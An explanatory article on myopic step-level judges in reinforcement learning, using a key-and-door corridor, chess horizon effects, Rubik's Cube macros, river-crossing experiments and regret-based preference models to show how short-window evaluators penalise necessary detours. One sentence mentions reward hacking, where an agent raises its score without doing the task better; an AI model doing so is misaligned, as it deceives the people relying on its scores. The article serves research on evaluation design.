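# Myopic evaluators and steps that look worse but are necessary

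## How step-by-step judging of an agent works

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually learns to favour behaviour that scores well. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models that browse the web or write software. The score can come from the task itself, as with a win at chess, or from a judge (or evaluator), which is a person, model or program that rates the agent's behaviour. Many judges rate an attempt piece by piece. A judge that sees only one step or a few is myopic, because it has to assess whether things got better without seeing where the attempt leads. Such a judge can give a low score to a step that looks like a loss but that the task requires.

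### A corridor with a locked door

Nine cells in a row are enough to show the difficulty.

| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | | | | start | | | locked door | | goal |

The agent starts in cell 4 and has to reach cell 8. A locked door stands between cells 6 and 7, and the key is in cell 0. On each step the agent moves one cell left or right and receives a penalty of 1. It picks up the key when it reaches cell 0, and can then pass through the door with no extra penalty. If it walks into the door without the key, it stays in cell 6 and still receives the penalty for that step. The best route takes twelve steps, four left to the key and then eight right to the goal, so the agent has to begin by moving away from the goal.

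*Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) describes key-and-door puzzles as a common testbed for methods that trace a reward back to the actions that led to it. The paper uses a version with two rooms, where the agent must find a key in the first to unlock the second.

### States, rewards and values

The state, $s$, is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In the corridor, it is a pair that gives the agent's cell and whether it has the key, such as (4, no key). The key is included because an agent in cell 6 can go on only if it has it. An action, $a$, is what the agent does in a state, here a move left or right. A transition, $(s, a, s')$, is one complete step, consisting of the state, the action and the state that follows. The reward, $r = R(s, a)$, is the number the agent receives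 for the step, which is always −1 in the corridor.

The return adds up the rewards from some moment $t$ to the end of the attempt:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount, $\gamma$, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward twelve steps away keeps about 28 percent of its weight. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximizes only the next reward, and textbooks call it myopic. This myopia is a property of the agent's objective and doesn't depend on what the judge can see. The corridor uses $\gamma = 1$, so the best route has a return of −12.

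A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule of behaviour: the probability that it takes each action in each state. "Go left until you have the key, then go right" is a policy, and in the corridor it is the best one. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there onward if it follows a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The value under the best policy is written $V^*$. In the corridor, $V^*$ is minus the number of steps left. With the key, cell $c$ has the value $-(8 - c)$. Without it, the agent must first walk back to cell 0, so the value is $-(c + 8)$. Cell 4 is therefore worth −4 to an agent with the key and −12 to an agent without it, although both are the same distance from the goal.

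Advantage compares actions within a state. Let $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ be the return to expect from taking action $a$ once and following the policy afterwards. Then

$$A^{\pi}(s, a) = Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

is how much better or worse that action is than the policy's usual choice. A policy is optimal if no action in any state has a positive advantage over it, as *Reinforcement Learning with Options and State Representation* (2024) points out, so under the best policy the advantage, $A^*$, is zero for a best action and negative for any other. At the start of the corridor a step left costs 1 and leads to a state worth −11. The total is −12, exactly the value of the starting state, and the advantage is 0. A step right costs 1 and leads to a state worth −13, which makes −14 and an advantage of −2: the agent has paid for the step and will pay again to undo it. (The sum of such losses over a stretch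 of steps is its regret.)

Advantage matters for judging because it separates the quality of an action from the difficulty of the situation. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a high reward in an easy state and a moderate one in a hard state may reflect equally good choices. Many training algorithms also use advantage, making an action more likely when its estimated advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

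### Which step earned the reward

An agent in training has to learn these values from experience. In the corridor, the individual rewards don't help because every step carries the same penalty in either direction. Only the total reward distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one, and it doesn't show which steps made the difference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the vast number of decisions behind it.

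Suppose one agent takes the best route, and another first walks right to the door, finds it locked, goes back for the key and then reaches the goal. The second attempt takes 16 steps, of which the first two were mistakes and the other fourteen were the best moves available. A simple training method cannot tell the mistakes from the good moves. GRPO, a popular algorithm for language models, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, notes that it gives every token (the small unit of text that a language model writes) within an attempt the same advantage. If we apply this method to the steps in the corridor, with these two attempts as the group, the average return is −14. Every step of the short attempt then scores +2 and every step of the long one −2, before any rescaling. The last eight steps are the same moves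 from the same states in both attempts, but the algorithm rewards them in the short attempt and penalises them in the long one.

Over enough attempts such errors tend to average out, and training on outcomes alone has had large successes. The best known is DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to solve mathematical problems from rewards for correct final answers. Averaging is harder on longer tasks. Zhang estimates that a typical piece of written reasoning runs from 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. An agent that uses tools may take from 10 to more than 100 turns and use several hundred thousand tokens, and a wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In *The Horizon Gap*, which covers 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also found that a single reward or pass/fail check carries less information as tasks grow longer,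 and that researchers respond by building step-level signals.

A full account of credit would also include how necessary an action was for the outcome, not just whether a perfect agent might have taken it. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small world in which the first action alone decides whether the agent gets the reward. Every later action is optimal because nothing the agent does can change the result, but none of them contributes to it.

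A record of what happened may not show which action was better. In one of Zhang's proofs, a hidden coin flip fixes which of two actions the agent takes, and the reward is 1 either way. That record is consistent with the first action being half a point better than the second on average, or half a point worse. To compare the actions, one can restore the exact state, try each action from there under the same conditions, and compare the returns. In the corridor, if the agent is put back in cell 4 without the key and plays perfectly after its first step, going left returns −12 and going right returns −14. Outside toy worlds, this test is often impossible because, as Oh and colleagues observe, an agent cannot undo sending an email or deleting a file.

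### Who judges the steps

Designers therefore add judges that score the work in progress. An outcome reward rates the final result, while a process reward rates an intermediate step. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), that step can be a line of reasoning, a tool call or a turn in a dialogue.

The earliest such judges were people. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of PRM800K, a dataset for which human labellers checked chains of reasoning step by step. Such labels are accurate but slow and expensive to produce. A language model can replace the labeller. In CALM, which Pignatelli and colleagues proposed in 2024 for their key-and-door rooms, the model reads a description of the task and a single transition, drawn as two small text maps, and reports whether that transition achieved a subgoal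 such as picking up the key. A human annotator answered the same prompts as a standard of comparison. Vision-language models, which read images as well as text, can do similar work on screenshots or frames from a robot's camera.

Another option is to train a process reward model to judge the steps. It takes the task and the steps so far and, in its basic form, returns a number between 0 and 1. Designers disagree about what the number should represent. The models that Zheng and colleagues survey include some that predict whether a step is correct, one that also estimates the chance of eventual success, and one whose reward follows the share of the task already complete. AgentPRM, a model described in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), rates an agent's action by both its promise and its progress toward the goal. In the corridor, the first step left is correct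 and brings success nearer in time but takes the agent farther from the goal, so its score depends on what the number represents.

Training such a model requires labels, and the usual way to generate them automatically is Monte Carlo estimation, which lets the agent continue from a given step many times and counts how often it succeeds. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, object that this takes a lot of compute and that the counts can fail to reflect whether the step itself was right. They instead have a model write a check of each step and then predict whether the final answer is correct, and they reward it only for the prediction. This still reinforces careful checking, because careful checks improve the prediction. Oh and colleagues do without a separate judge. They compare an action's probability under a trained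 model with its probability under the starting model, and prove that the logarithm of the ratio, times a constant, equals the action's advantage. The proof assumes that training has reached its optimum and that the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the result is an approximation for a real model.

Step-level credit can improve results, although the reported gains are not always large. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), which trains a step-level critic from final successes and failures, reports improvements of at most 4.1 percentage points in success rate across five agent benchmarks. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that process rewards also complicate the design, require more computation, and can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

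### What happens to a verdict

A step-level verdict has four main uses. The most direct is as a training reward, which can supplement or replace the final reward. Zheng and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd, which scores each step of a mathematical solution and uses the scores as rewards in training. Adding step rewards to the final reward can change which policy is best, but one form of addition, potential-based shaping, does not.

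The judge can also choose among candidates while the agent is working. The agent proposes several next actions, or makes several complete attempts, and carries out or submits the one with the highest score. This doesn't require training the agent. Oh and colleagues tested their scores this way, by picking the best of eight attempts. A third use is filtering data. Developers collect many attempts, discard low-scoring steps or attempts, and train the next model on the rest. The last use is monitoring, where a low score triggers an alert during a run or helps an engineer find the step where a failed run went wrong.

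The effect of a mistaken verdict depends on how the verdict is used. If it is used as a reward, an undeserved penalty on the first step left is only one term in the total, and the reward for reaching the goal may outweigh it. If the judge chooses between left and right, the same mistake sends the agent to the door, and if the judge repeats it at every step, the agent never fetches the key. If the verdict is used to filter training data, the mistake removes the opening steps, which the next model needs to learn. If it is used to monitor the agent, the mistake may halt a run that was going well.

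Evaluation can also miss these mistakes. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents on long tasks and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If both measure distance to the goal, an agent that hurries to the locked door scores well in both training and testing.

In its first move in the corridor, the agent goes from cell 4 to cell 3 and does not yet have the key. Its distance from the goal grows from 4 to 5, but the value of its state rises from −12 to −11. The move begins a necessary detour, a stretch that lowers the measure of progress and that no successful attempt from that state can avoid. How would a judge who sees only this step evaluate it?

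## Steps that look worse and are needed

A judge that scores by distance to the goal marks this first step as a loss. It would give the same mark to an agent that already had the key and moved left for no reason, even though only that second agent made a mistake.

Write $\Phi(s)$ for the progress score of a state, with higher numbers for more progress. In the corridor it is minus the distance to the goal, so it starts at −4. A step $(s, a, s')$ looks worse and is needed if it meets these conditions:

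- The score falls: $\Phi(s') < \Phi(s)$.
- The action is a best one: $A^*(s, a) = 0$.
- Every successful route from $s$ drops below $\Phi(s)$ at some point.

The first step left meets all the conditions. They apply to a step from a particular state, regardless of the agent's earlier steps. An agent that has walked to the locked door has wasted two steps, but its walk back from there is still a necessary detour.

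The definition also depends on the score. If the judge used $V^*$ instead of distance, every step on the best route, including the first, would raise the score by 1. In a task without chance events, where every step has a negative reward, no best action lowers $V^*$. So in such a task, necessary detours exist only if the score differs from $V^*$.

The last condition separates steps that are needed from steps that are merely allowed. Suppose the door also has a dial that opens it after a fixed number of turns, each taking one step. The agent can now reach the goal without the key, so whether the first step to the left is needed depends on how many turns the dial requires.

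| Turns of the dial | Steps using the dial | Steps using the key | A* of the first step left | Standing of that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 12 | −1 | a mistake |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | 0 | allowed |
| 9 | 13 | 12 | 0 | best, but avoidable |
| no dial | none | 12 | 0 | needed |

If a judge's assessment keeps the agent from going left, the agent takes no extra steps when the dial needs eight turns and one extra step when it needs nine. If there is no dial, the agent never reaches the goal.

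### Where such steps come from

The corridor is an example of fetching a tool. How far the score falls depends on where the objects are. If the key had been in cell 5, the task would involve no detour.

Other detours undo a condition that already holds. In the blocks world, a classic test for planning programs, a robot arm moves one block at a time. In one example, the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the score counts how many of those two conditions hold. At the start, A is on B and C is beside them on the table, so the score is 1. The arm cannot lift B while A is on top, so it has to take A off, which drops the score to 0. It can then finish the tower by putting B on C and A on B.

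A program can also get itself into this position. In the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle that Gerald Sussman described in the early 1970s, C starts on top of A, and B stands beside them. If a planner that deals with one condition at a time begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table, puts A on B, and arrives at exactly the position above. If it begins with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A, and then has to take the pile apart to free A. Yet moving C to the table, B onto C, and then A onto B solves the puzzle in three moves without ever lowering the score. The starting position therefore doesn't require a detour, but the planner makes one necessary by satisfying a condition too early.

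Some steps cause a loss before they lead to a gain. Chess players usually count a queen as nine points. In a smothered mate, White moves the queen next to the black king, a rook has to take it, and a knight then gives checkmate because the king's own pieces block its escape. White loses nine points of material one move before winning. Such a sacrifice is often the best move without being necessary, since White might also win more slowly while keeping the queen.

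An agent may also need a detour to get information. Suppose the door opens with a four-digit code instead of a key, the code is written on the wall of cell 0, and the lock jams permanently after one wrong entry. An agent that walks straight to the door and guesses has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the detour to cell 0 isn't strictly necessary. For tasks with hidden information, the definition therefore has to take into account what the agent knows. A detour is needed if no plan available to the agent reliably reaches the goal without it.

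Finally, some work has to stay broken for a while. Suppose a program passes 40 tests, and a programmer changes what one of its functions returns. The program calls that function in twelve places, and the calls no longer fit it, so 15 tests fail until the programmer has updated every call. Programmers can often avoid this by keeping the old function beside the new one, moving the calls across one by one and then deleting the old version, but this takes more edits. As with the nine-turn dial, the quickest route may involve a drop that a slower route avoids. The drop also disappears if the judge scores all the edits as a single step.

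### Telling a detour from a mistake

Several other events lower a progress score, or should. Small changes to the corridor show how these events differ. In the third row of the table, the agent can spend a step dropping the key, which then slides back to cell 0. In the last row, the agent thinks the key is equally likely to be in cell 3 or cell 6.

| Event | Distance to goal | Value of the state | A* |
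|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary detour: moves from cell 4 to 3 without the key | 4 to 5 | −12 to −11 | 0 |
| Wasted detour: moves from cell 4 to 3 with the key | 4 to 5 | −4 to −5 | −2 |
| Setback: drops the key in cell 5 | 3 to 3 | −3 to −13 | −11 |
| Sensible exploration: looks in cell 3 and finds nothing | 4 to 5 | −6 to −5 | 0 |

Scoring steps by distance to the goal rates the necessary detour and the wasted detour the same, and it misses the setback entirely, although the setback is by far the largest loss. Knowing whether the agent holds the key gives a judge enough information to tell the two detours apart. The agent's position alone is not enough to do this from this one step, however well the judge understands the corridor.

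The exploring agent was right to look in cell 3 first, even though it found nothing there. That route takes six steps wherever the key is. Going to cell 6 first takes four steps if the key is there and ten if it isn't, an average of seven. When the key is in cell 6, a judge with hindsight can call the look in cell 3 a waste of two steps. But the agent couldn't have known where the key was, and penalising it for looking there would train it to gamble on a route that takes longer on average.

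A setback can also happen without anyone making a mistake. If a gust of wind blows the key back to cell 0, the state's value drops by the same ten points, even though the agent's action may have been the best one available. Conversely, undoing something can be progress. When the arm takes A off B, it is one move closer to finishing the tower.

These distinctions require different knowledge. A judge needs only the two states to see that the score fell. To recognise a setback, it must estimate how much work remains from each state, and to call a detour wasted, it must know of a better action that the agent could have chosen. Calling a detour necessary requires the most knowledge, because the judge must rule out every route that avoids a drop in score. A log of successful attempts is not enough to rule them out. Even if a thousand successes all include the drop, there may be a route without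 it that nobody tried. A single success without the drop, however, is enough to show that it is unnecessary.

No efficient general method for this kind of question is known. In *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (2014), the planning researcher Jörg Hoffmann shows that it is PSPACE-hard to recognise local minima, which are states from which an agent cannot improve its score without first lowering it. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. From any planning task, Hoffmann builds a second task whose starting state is a local minimum exactly when the original has no solution, so a program that could always recognise local minima could also tell whether any planning task is solvable. The result is about planning tasks in general, and particular ones, such as the corridor, can be easy.

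### How long a window the corridor needs

A judge that watches for long enough will see the detour pay off. On the best route, the distance to the goal changes like this:

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Distance | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

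Suppose the judge compares the first and last states in its window, and the window opens at the start. With a window of up to 7 steps, it records a loss. At 8 steps the two states are equal, and at 9 the agent is one cell ahead. Adding up the changes step by step gives the same answer, because the losses on the way out cancel the gains on the way back.

A window of 9 steps is still too short if the judge compares this agent with a rival that walks to the locked door and stays there. The rival is at distance 2 from its second step onward. After 9 steps, the judge ranks the rival higher because the agent with the key is still at distance 3. The two tie after 10 steps, and the agent with the key ranks higher only after 11.

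If the key lies $k$ cells behind the start and the dead end $m$ cells ahead of it, the agent first beats its starting score after $2k + 1$ steps and first beats its score at the dead end after $2k + m + 1$. With $k = 4$ and $m = 2$, these are 9 and 11 steps. An agent already at the dead end needs $2(k + m) + 1 = 13$ steps to improve its score. Each extra cell between the start and the key adds two steps to all three windows, so no fixed window is long enough for every corridor.

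Planning researchers measure nearly the same quantity. Their programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, guided by an estimate of the distance to it. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) defines an exit as a state with the same estimate as the current one, from which one more step lowers the estimate. The exit distance is the number of steps needed to reach an exit. A state is a local minimum if every path to an exit temporarily raises the estimate, and it lies on a flat stretch called a bench if some path avoids the rise. In the corridor, the locked door is a local minimum with an exit distance of 12, because the agent needs twelve steps to fetch the key and return to cell 6, and the thirteenth takes it through the door.

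The start is not a local minimum, because a step right immediately improves the score. But every route from the start to the goal includes a detour. A search for local minima would flag the door but miss the start, where the agent first has to choose between left and right.

In *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), Hoffmann worked out the exit distances for 30 families of planning tasks. He studied an estimate called $h^+$, the length of the shortest plan in a simplified world where actions never undo anything. In that version of the corridor, an agent that walks from cell 4 to the key also remains in cell 4, so it never has to walk back. It needs four steps left and four steps right, so $h^+$ is 8. The local minimum becomes a bench, because $h^+$ is 8 in every cell until the agent has the key. After that, it falls by 1 with each step toward the goal. Hoffmann found that Grid, a domain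 of keys and locks, has no local minima under $h^+$.

With this estimate as its score, a judge would neither penalise nor reward the walk to the key, and it would score left and right the same for the first four steps. The window is still shorter than it was with distance to the goal. The exit is 4 steps from the start, so the first improvement comes at the fifth step instead of the ninth.

*Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* also records which families of tasks have a constant upper limit on their exit distances, however large the task. One window length is enough for every task in such a family. Without a limit, as with distance to the goal in ever longer corridors, the window has to grow with the task.

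Early chess programs had this problem. A program of the 1970s searched sequences of moves to a certain depth and scored the position at the end of each. In 1973 Hans Berliner, in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, gave the name "horizon effect" to errors caused by a bad interaction between the stopping rule and the scoring rule. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* reproduces an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which Black's pawns are about to trap and capture a white bishop. A program that looks three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) finds that the bishop can retreat, a black pawn advances, and the bishop takes that pawn. The search stops there, so the program counts White a pawn ahead, although White will still lose the bishop.

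In this example a short window makes a loss look like a gain, but it can also make a winning sacrifice look like a mistake. A program that stops searching just after the rook has taken the queen counts a loss of nine points and rejects the winning move. Berliner argued that programs built this way could not be extended to play at master level. Much deeper search later proved him wrong, and in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue still had a horizon, but it searched far enough ahead that fewer decisive combinations lay beyond it.

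### Subgoals that have to come undone

The corridor's layout forces the detour, but in other tasks the detour comes from how the goal divides into subgoals. *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) starts from the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that splits a goal into subgoals and achieves them one at a time. This method works only if the subgoals can be ordered so that the program never has to undo one it has already achieved. Korf calls such subgoals serialisable.

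Reaching the next subgoal in Rubik's Cube, such as "this corner piece is in its place", generally means moving pieces that were already right. Korf observed that every published method for solving the cube breaks finished parts, at least temporarily. This observation covers only the methods people had found, and it doesn't prove that every possible solution from every position must do the same.

A progress score might still give useful guidance on average, so Korf tested four of them on the 2 × 2 × 2 cube. This cube has 3,674,160 positions, few enough for a computer to find the shortest solution to each. The hardest positions are 11 moves from solved, and the average is 8.76. The first score counted the pieces that were in the right place and orientation. The second gave separate points for place and orientation, the third counted neighbouring pairs that fitted together, and the fourth added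 up the moves each piece would need on its own. Korf then took all the positions with a given score and averaged their true distances from the goal.

For almost every value of every score, that average lay within 10 percent of 8.76. The one clear exception was that positions that scored as nearly solved were farther from the solution than the average position. None of the scores had any positive correlation with true progress. This is a worse problem than a necessary detour, because the distance score in the corridor is wrong about the walk to the key but right about the walk back, while on the cube a judge can learn almost nothing from it about moves in either direction.

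Korf's remedy was to treat a fixed sequence of moves, called a macro-operator or macro, as a single step. A macro may undo subgoals that have already been achieved, but by the end it restores them all and achieves one more. A program with a table of such macros solves the cube one subgoal at a time. An evaluator that checked the cube only after each macro would find steady progress, while one that checked after every move would repeatedly find finished work undone.

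Some clashes between subgoals come from the choice of subgoals, not from the task itself. Korf points out that this is the case in the blocks world. The General Problem Solver can handle every stacking problem there if we add the subgoal that the bottom block stands on the table and then build from the bottom up. A score can follow the same idea by counting only the part of the tower that is correct from the table upward. With A on B and C beside them, that part is C alone. Taking A off leaves the score at 1, so this step no longer looks worse.

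Subgoals that each require getting one move closer to the goal are always serialisable. Korf notes that for the cube, the only way to check such a subgoal is by exhaustive search or a table of its results. These subgoals use the score $V^*$ again, which has no detours but is available only to someone who has already solved the problem.

### Whether people balk at moving backward

Psychologists have looked for the same reluctance in people, using an old river-crossing puzzle. Three hobbits and three orcs (missionaries and cannibals in older versions) must cross in a boat that holds two and needs someone to row it. If the orcs ever outnumber the hobbits on either bank, they kill the hobbits. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings, and the number of travellers on the far bank after each one is 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6. Each return trip lowers the count, and the sixth crossing lowers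 it most, because a hobbit and an orc both have to go back. Every solution includes that crossing. The count doesn't rise above its earlier level of 4 until the ninth crossing, so a judge comparing the counts before and after a series of moves, starting just before the sixth, would need a window of four crossings to see an improvement.

If people dislike moving away from the goal, they should get stuck at the double return, known as state 5 because it follows the fifth crossing. Thomas (1974), Greeno (1974), and Jeffries and colleagues (1977) found that people had unusual difficulty there and at state 2. Knowles and Delaney (2005), in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, largely replicated the pattern with University of Florida students who solved the puzzle on a screen. The control group visited states 2 and 5 significantly more often than the average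 of the other states, and also tried more illegal moves there. Following Thomas, Knowles and Delaney suggest that the double return feels more like backtracking than progress.

The rules of the puzzle complicate this explanation. At state 5 the boat can carry five different loads, three of which are illegal. Both legal loads send two travellers back, and one of them undoes the previous crossing. Someone who wants to send back only one traveller has no legal way to do it. Reluctance to retreat would therefore lead to illegal moves, but so would choosing at random, since most of the loads are illegal.

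State 2 is harder still to explain as a fear of moving backward. The correct move sends two orcs across and raises the count from 1 to 3, more than any other legal move does. According to Knowles and Delaney, people still hesitate, probably because the move leaves three orcs and no hobbits on the far bank, which looks like a dead end to anyone who hasn't planned the next trip. So only one of the two hardest states requires a retreat. A cleaner test would compare two states that have the same number of illegal options, where only one of the states requires moving away from the goal.

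Knowles and Delaney also excluded anyone who needed help after 20 minutes, which removed 6 of 70 students from their first experiment and 10 of 91 from their second. If some of these students got stuck because they refused to send two travellers back, the averages understate the effect.

A second dispute is about how people think when they solve the puzzle. Jeffries, Polson and colleagues, in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, gave people four versions with different cover stories. The story greatly affected how many illegal moves people made, but not how many legal ones. Their model assumed that people consider the possible moves in a fixed order, prefer moves that bring them closer to the goal, remember earlier positions, and check imperfectly for illegal moves. It accounted for the results from all four versions.

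Schmalhofer and Polson (1986) later tested that assumption in *A production system model for human problem solving*, giving 120 students a larger puzzle with five pairs of travellers and a boat for three. Two groups saw a list of the possible moves and the position each would lead to, in a different order for each group, and a third saw no list. If people normally work out such positions in their heads, the lists should have saved them effort. All three groups needed about the same number of legal moves, averaging 27.9, 27.9 and 27.1. Schmalhofer and Polson conclude that people solving these puzzles don't work out where a move leads before they make it, which would make them even more short-sighted than a judge with a window of one step. But the researchers also conclude that the students ignored the lists, so the students may still have been thinking ahead without them.

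The earlier model had also failed on this larger puzzle unless its designers added assumptions that Schmalhofer and Polson call baroque. Schmalhofer and Polson's replacement switches at random between moving as many travellers as possible toward the goal and keeping hobbits and orcs in balance. It also has two rules against retreat. One usually rejects a move that would reverse the last one, and the other can stop the program from bringing hobbits back once all of them are across. The model fitted behaviour well on three puzzles with different structures. This makes it plausible that people are biased against undoing moves, although a model with six adjustable parameters can fit well for more than one reason.

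Knowles and Delaney also tried penalising mistakes. Whenever students in one group let the orcs outnumber the hobbits, they had to rate ten words for pleasantness before they could go on. In the second experiment this group made an average of 2.4 illegal moves per puzzle, compared with 6.5 in the group without a penalty. The number of legal moves did not differ significantly between the groups. The penalty made the students more careful about the rules, but there was no sign that it helped them find a shorter way across the river.

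## What a verdict on a short segment measures

A judge who sees only a short segment isn't necessarily short-sighted, because the verdict also depends on the standard the judge applies. A judge who sees only the step from cell 4 to cell 3 can still approve of it if the judge knows that the agent has no key, that the door is locked and where the key lies. A judge who measures distance to the goal can watch nine steps of the same attempt and still rank it below an attempt in which the agent stopped at the locked door.

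### Three readings of "that was a good step"

A good step may be one that collected reward, one that raised the progress score, or one that no other action would have beaten. Partial return measures the reward collected, and regret measures how far the step fell short of the best action. For the first move in the corridor, the three readings disagree:

| First move from cell 4 | Partial return | Change in progress score | Regret |
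|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | +1 | 2 |

Partial return ties the two moves, the distance score prefers right, and regret prefers left.

The difference matters for a common way of training agents, in which people compare two segments and a program looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. Most such programs assume that people go by partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared that assumption with one that uses regret. Under partial return, the probability that someone prefers segment $\sigma_1$ to segment $\sigma_2$ is

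$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big)$$

where $\text{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half and a large difference into near certainty. Under regret, it is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big), \qquad \text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} -A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

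In the corridor, a judge who follows the partial-return formula picks left half the time, and one who follows the regret formula picks left 88 percent of the time. A judge who applied the same rule to the change in distance would pick left 12 percent of the time.

In a task without chance events, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the regret of a segment becomes

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

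The regret of a whole attempt is thus the sum of the regrets of its steps. The agent that first walked to the locked door has a regret of 4, all from its two steps toward the door. A judge who knows $V^*$ can find both mistakes by looking at one transition at a time and doesn't need a longer window.

When the outcome depends partly on chance, the version with $A^*$ scores the decision without counting luck. Buying a lottery ticket that is a bad bet counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

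Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds toward a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash, so the loss falls just outside the clip, as in Berliner's chess example. In the other, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward, while the drive toward the wall has not reduced it yet, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash. If the escape was the best manoeuvre available, regret is lower for the escape, because the coming crash already lowers the value of the state in which the other clip ends.

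The two formulas agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of a task that has no chance events, because there is no future left to estimate. The choice between them matters when a segment ends before the task does.

### What one-step choices reveal about the goal

Suppose a judge follows one of these formulas and compares every possible pair of segments infinitely often. Knox and colleagues ask whether a program could use those answers to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that it always can if the judge uses regret, because the segments with zero regret rank highest, contain only best actions, and together show the best actions in every state. If the judge uses partial return, the answers are sometimes not enough to identify such a reward function, and they describe three ways this can happen.

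The corridor shows one of them. Every step earns −1, so all one-step comparisons are ties. They would also be ties if every step earned +1, but then the best policy would be never to reach the goal. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, but it can reverse what the agent should do when episodes can vary in length.

Another failure affects a judge who makes no random errors. Suppose an agent can leave a room by one step with a reward of −3 or by two steps with equal rewards. The longer route is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1, and worse if each has a reward of −2. In both cases, a judge who compares single steps prefers a step of the longer route to the one-step exit. The judge's choices show which step has the higher reward, but not how much higher. A judge who sometimes picks the other step provides more information,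 because how often this happens shows how close the two rewards are.

The remaining failure occurs only when segments are one transition long. The discount $\gamma$ first applies to the second reward, so it doesn't affect the partial return of a single step. Verdicts based on partial return then carry no information about how much the future should matter, and whoever trains the agent has to choose $\gamma$ without them. A verdict based on regret does depend on $\gamma$, through $V^*$, even for a one-step segment.

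These proofs describe ideal judges with unlimited patience. They show which kind of verdict would be more informative, but not which kind people give.

### Which reading people use

Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, a coin added $1, and a roadblock subtracted $1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred to hit a sheep, which left 50 participants and 1,812 preferences.

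Each formula's score is its cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the choices people made. A model that always assigns 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, so they typically gave the chosen segment a probability of roughly 54 and 57 percent, respectively. Regret described people's choices better, but neither formula came close to predicting every choice. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because participants could also answer "same", and any model's loss on that answer is at least 0.69.

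A further test isolated the effect of future reward by looking at pairs whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount. People still tended to prefer the segment that improved the value of the van's state more, with correlations of at least 0.3, even though the researchers had designed the game so that bad behaviour was easy to spot and the best route was hard to work out from most cells. However, the participants had played the game, knew every reward and could see the whole board, and few people who judge a robot or a language agent know as much.

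People may judge a segment by how it looks rather than by its partial return or regret. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated robot clips with each clip's return displayed above it. For pairs like the one the paper shows, most of them chose the clip with the lower return, because behaviour that earns more can still look clumsy or indirect. A necessary detour also looks indirect, so someone who judges by appearance could reject the walk to the key even if they ignore partial return.

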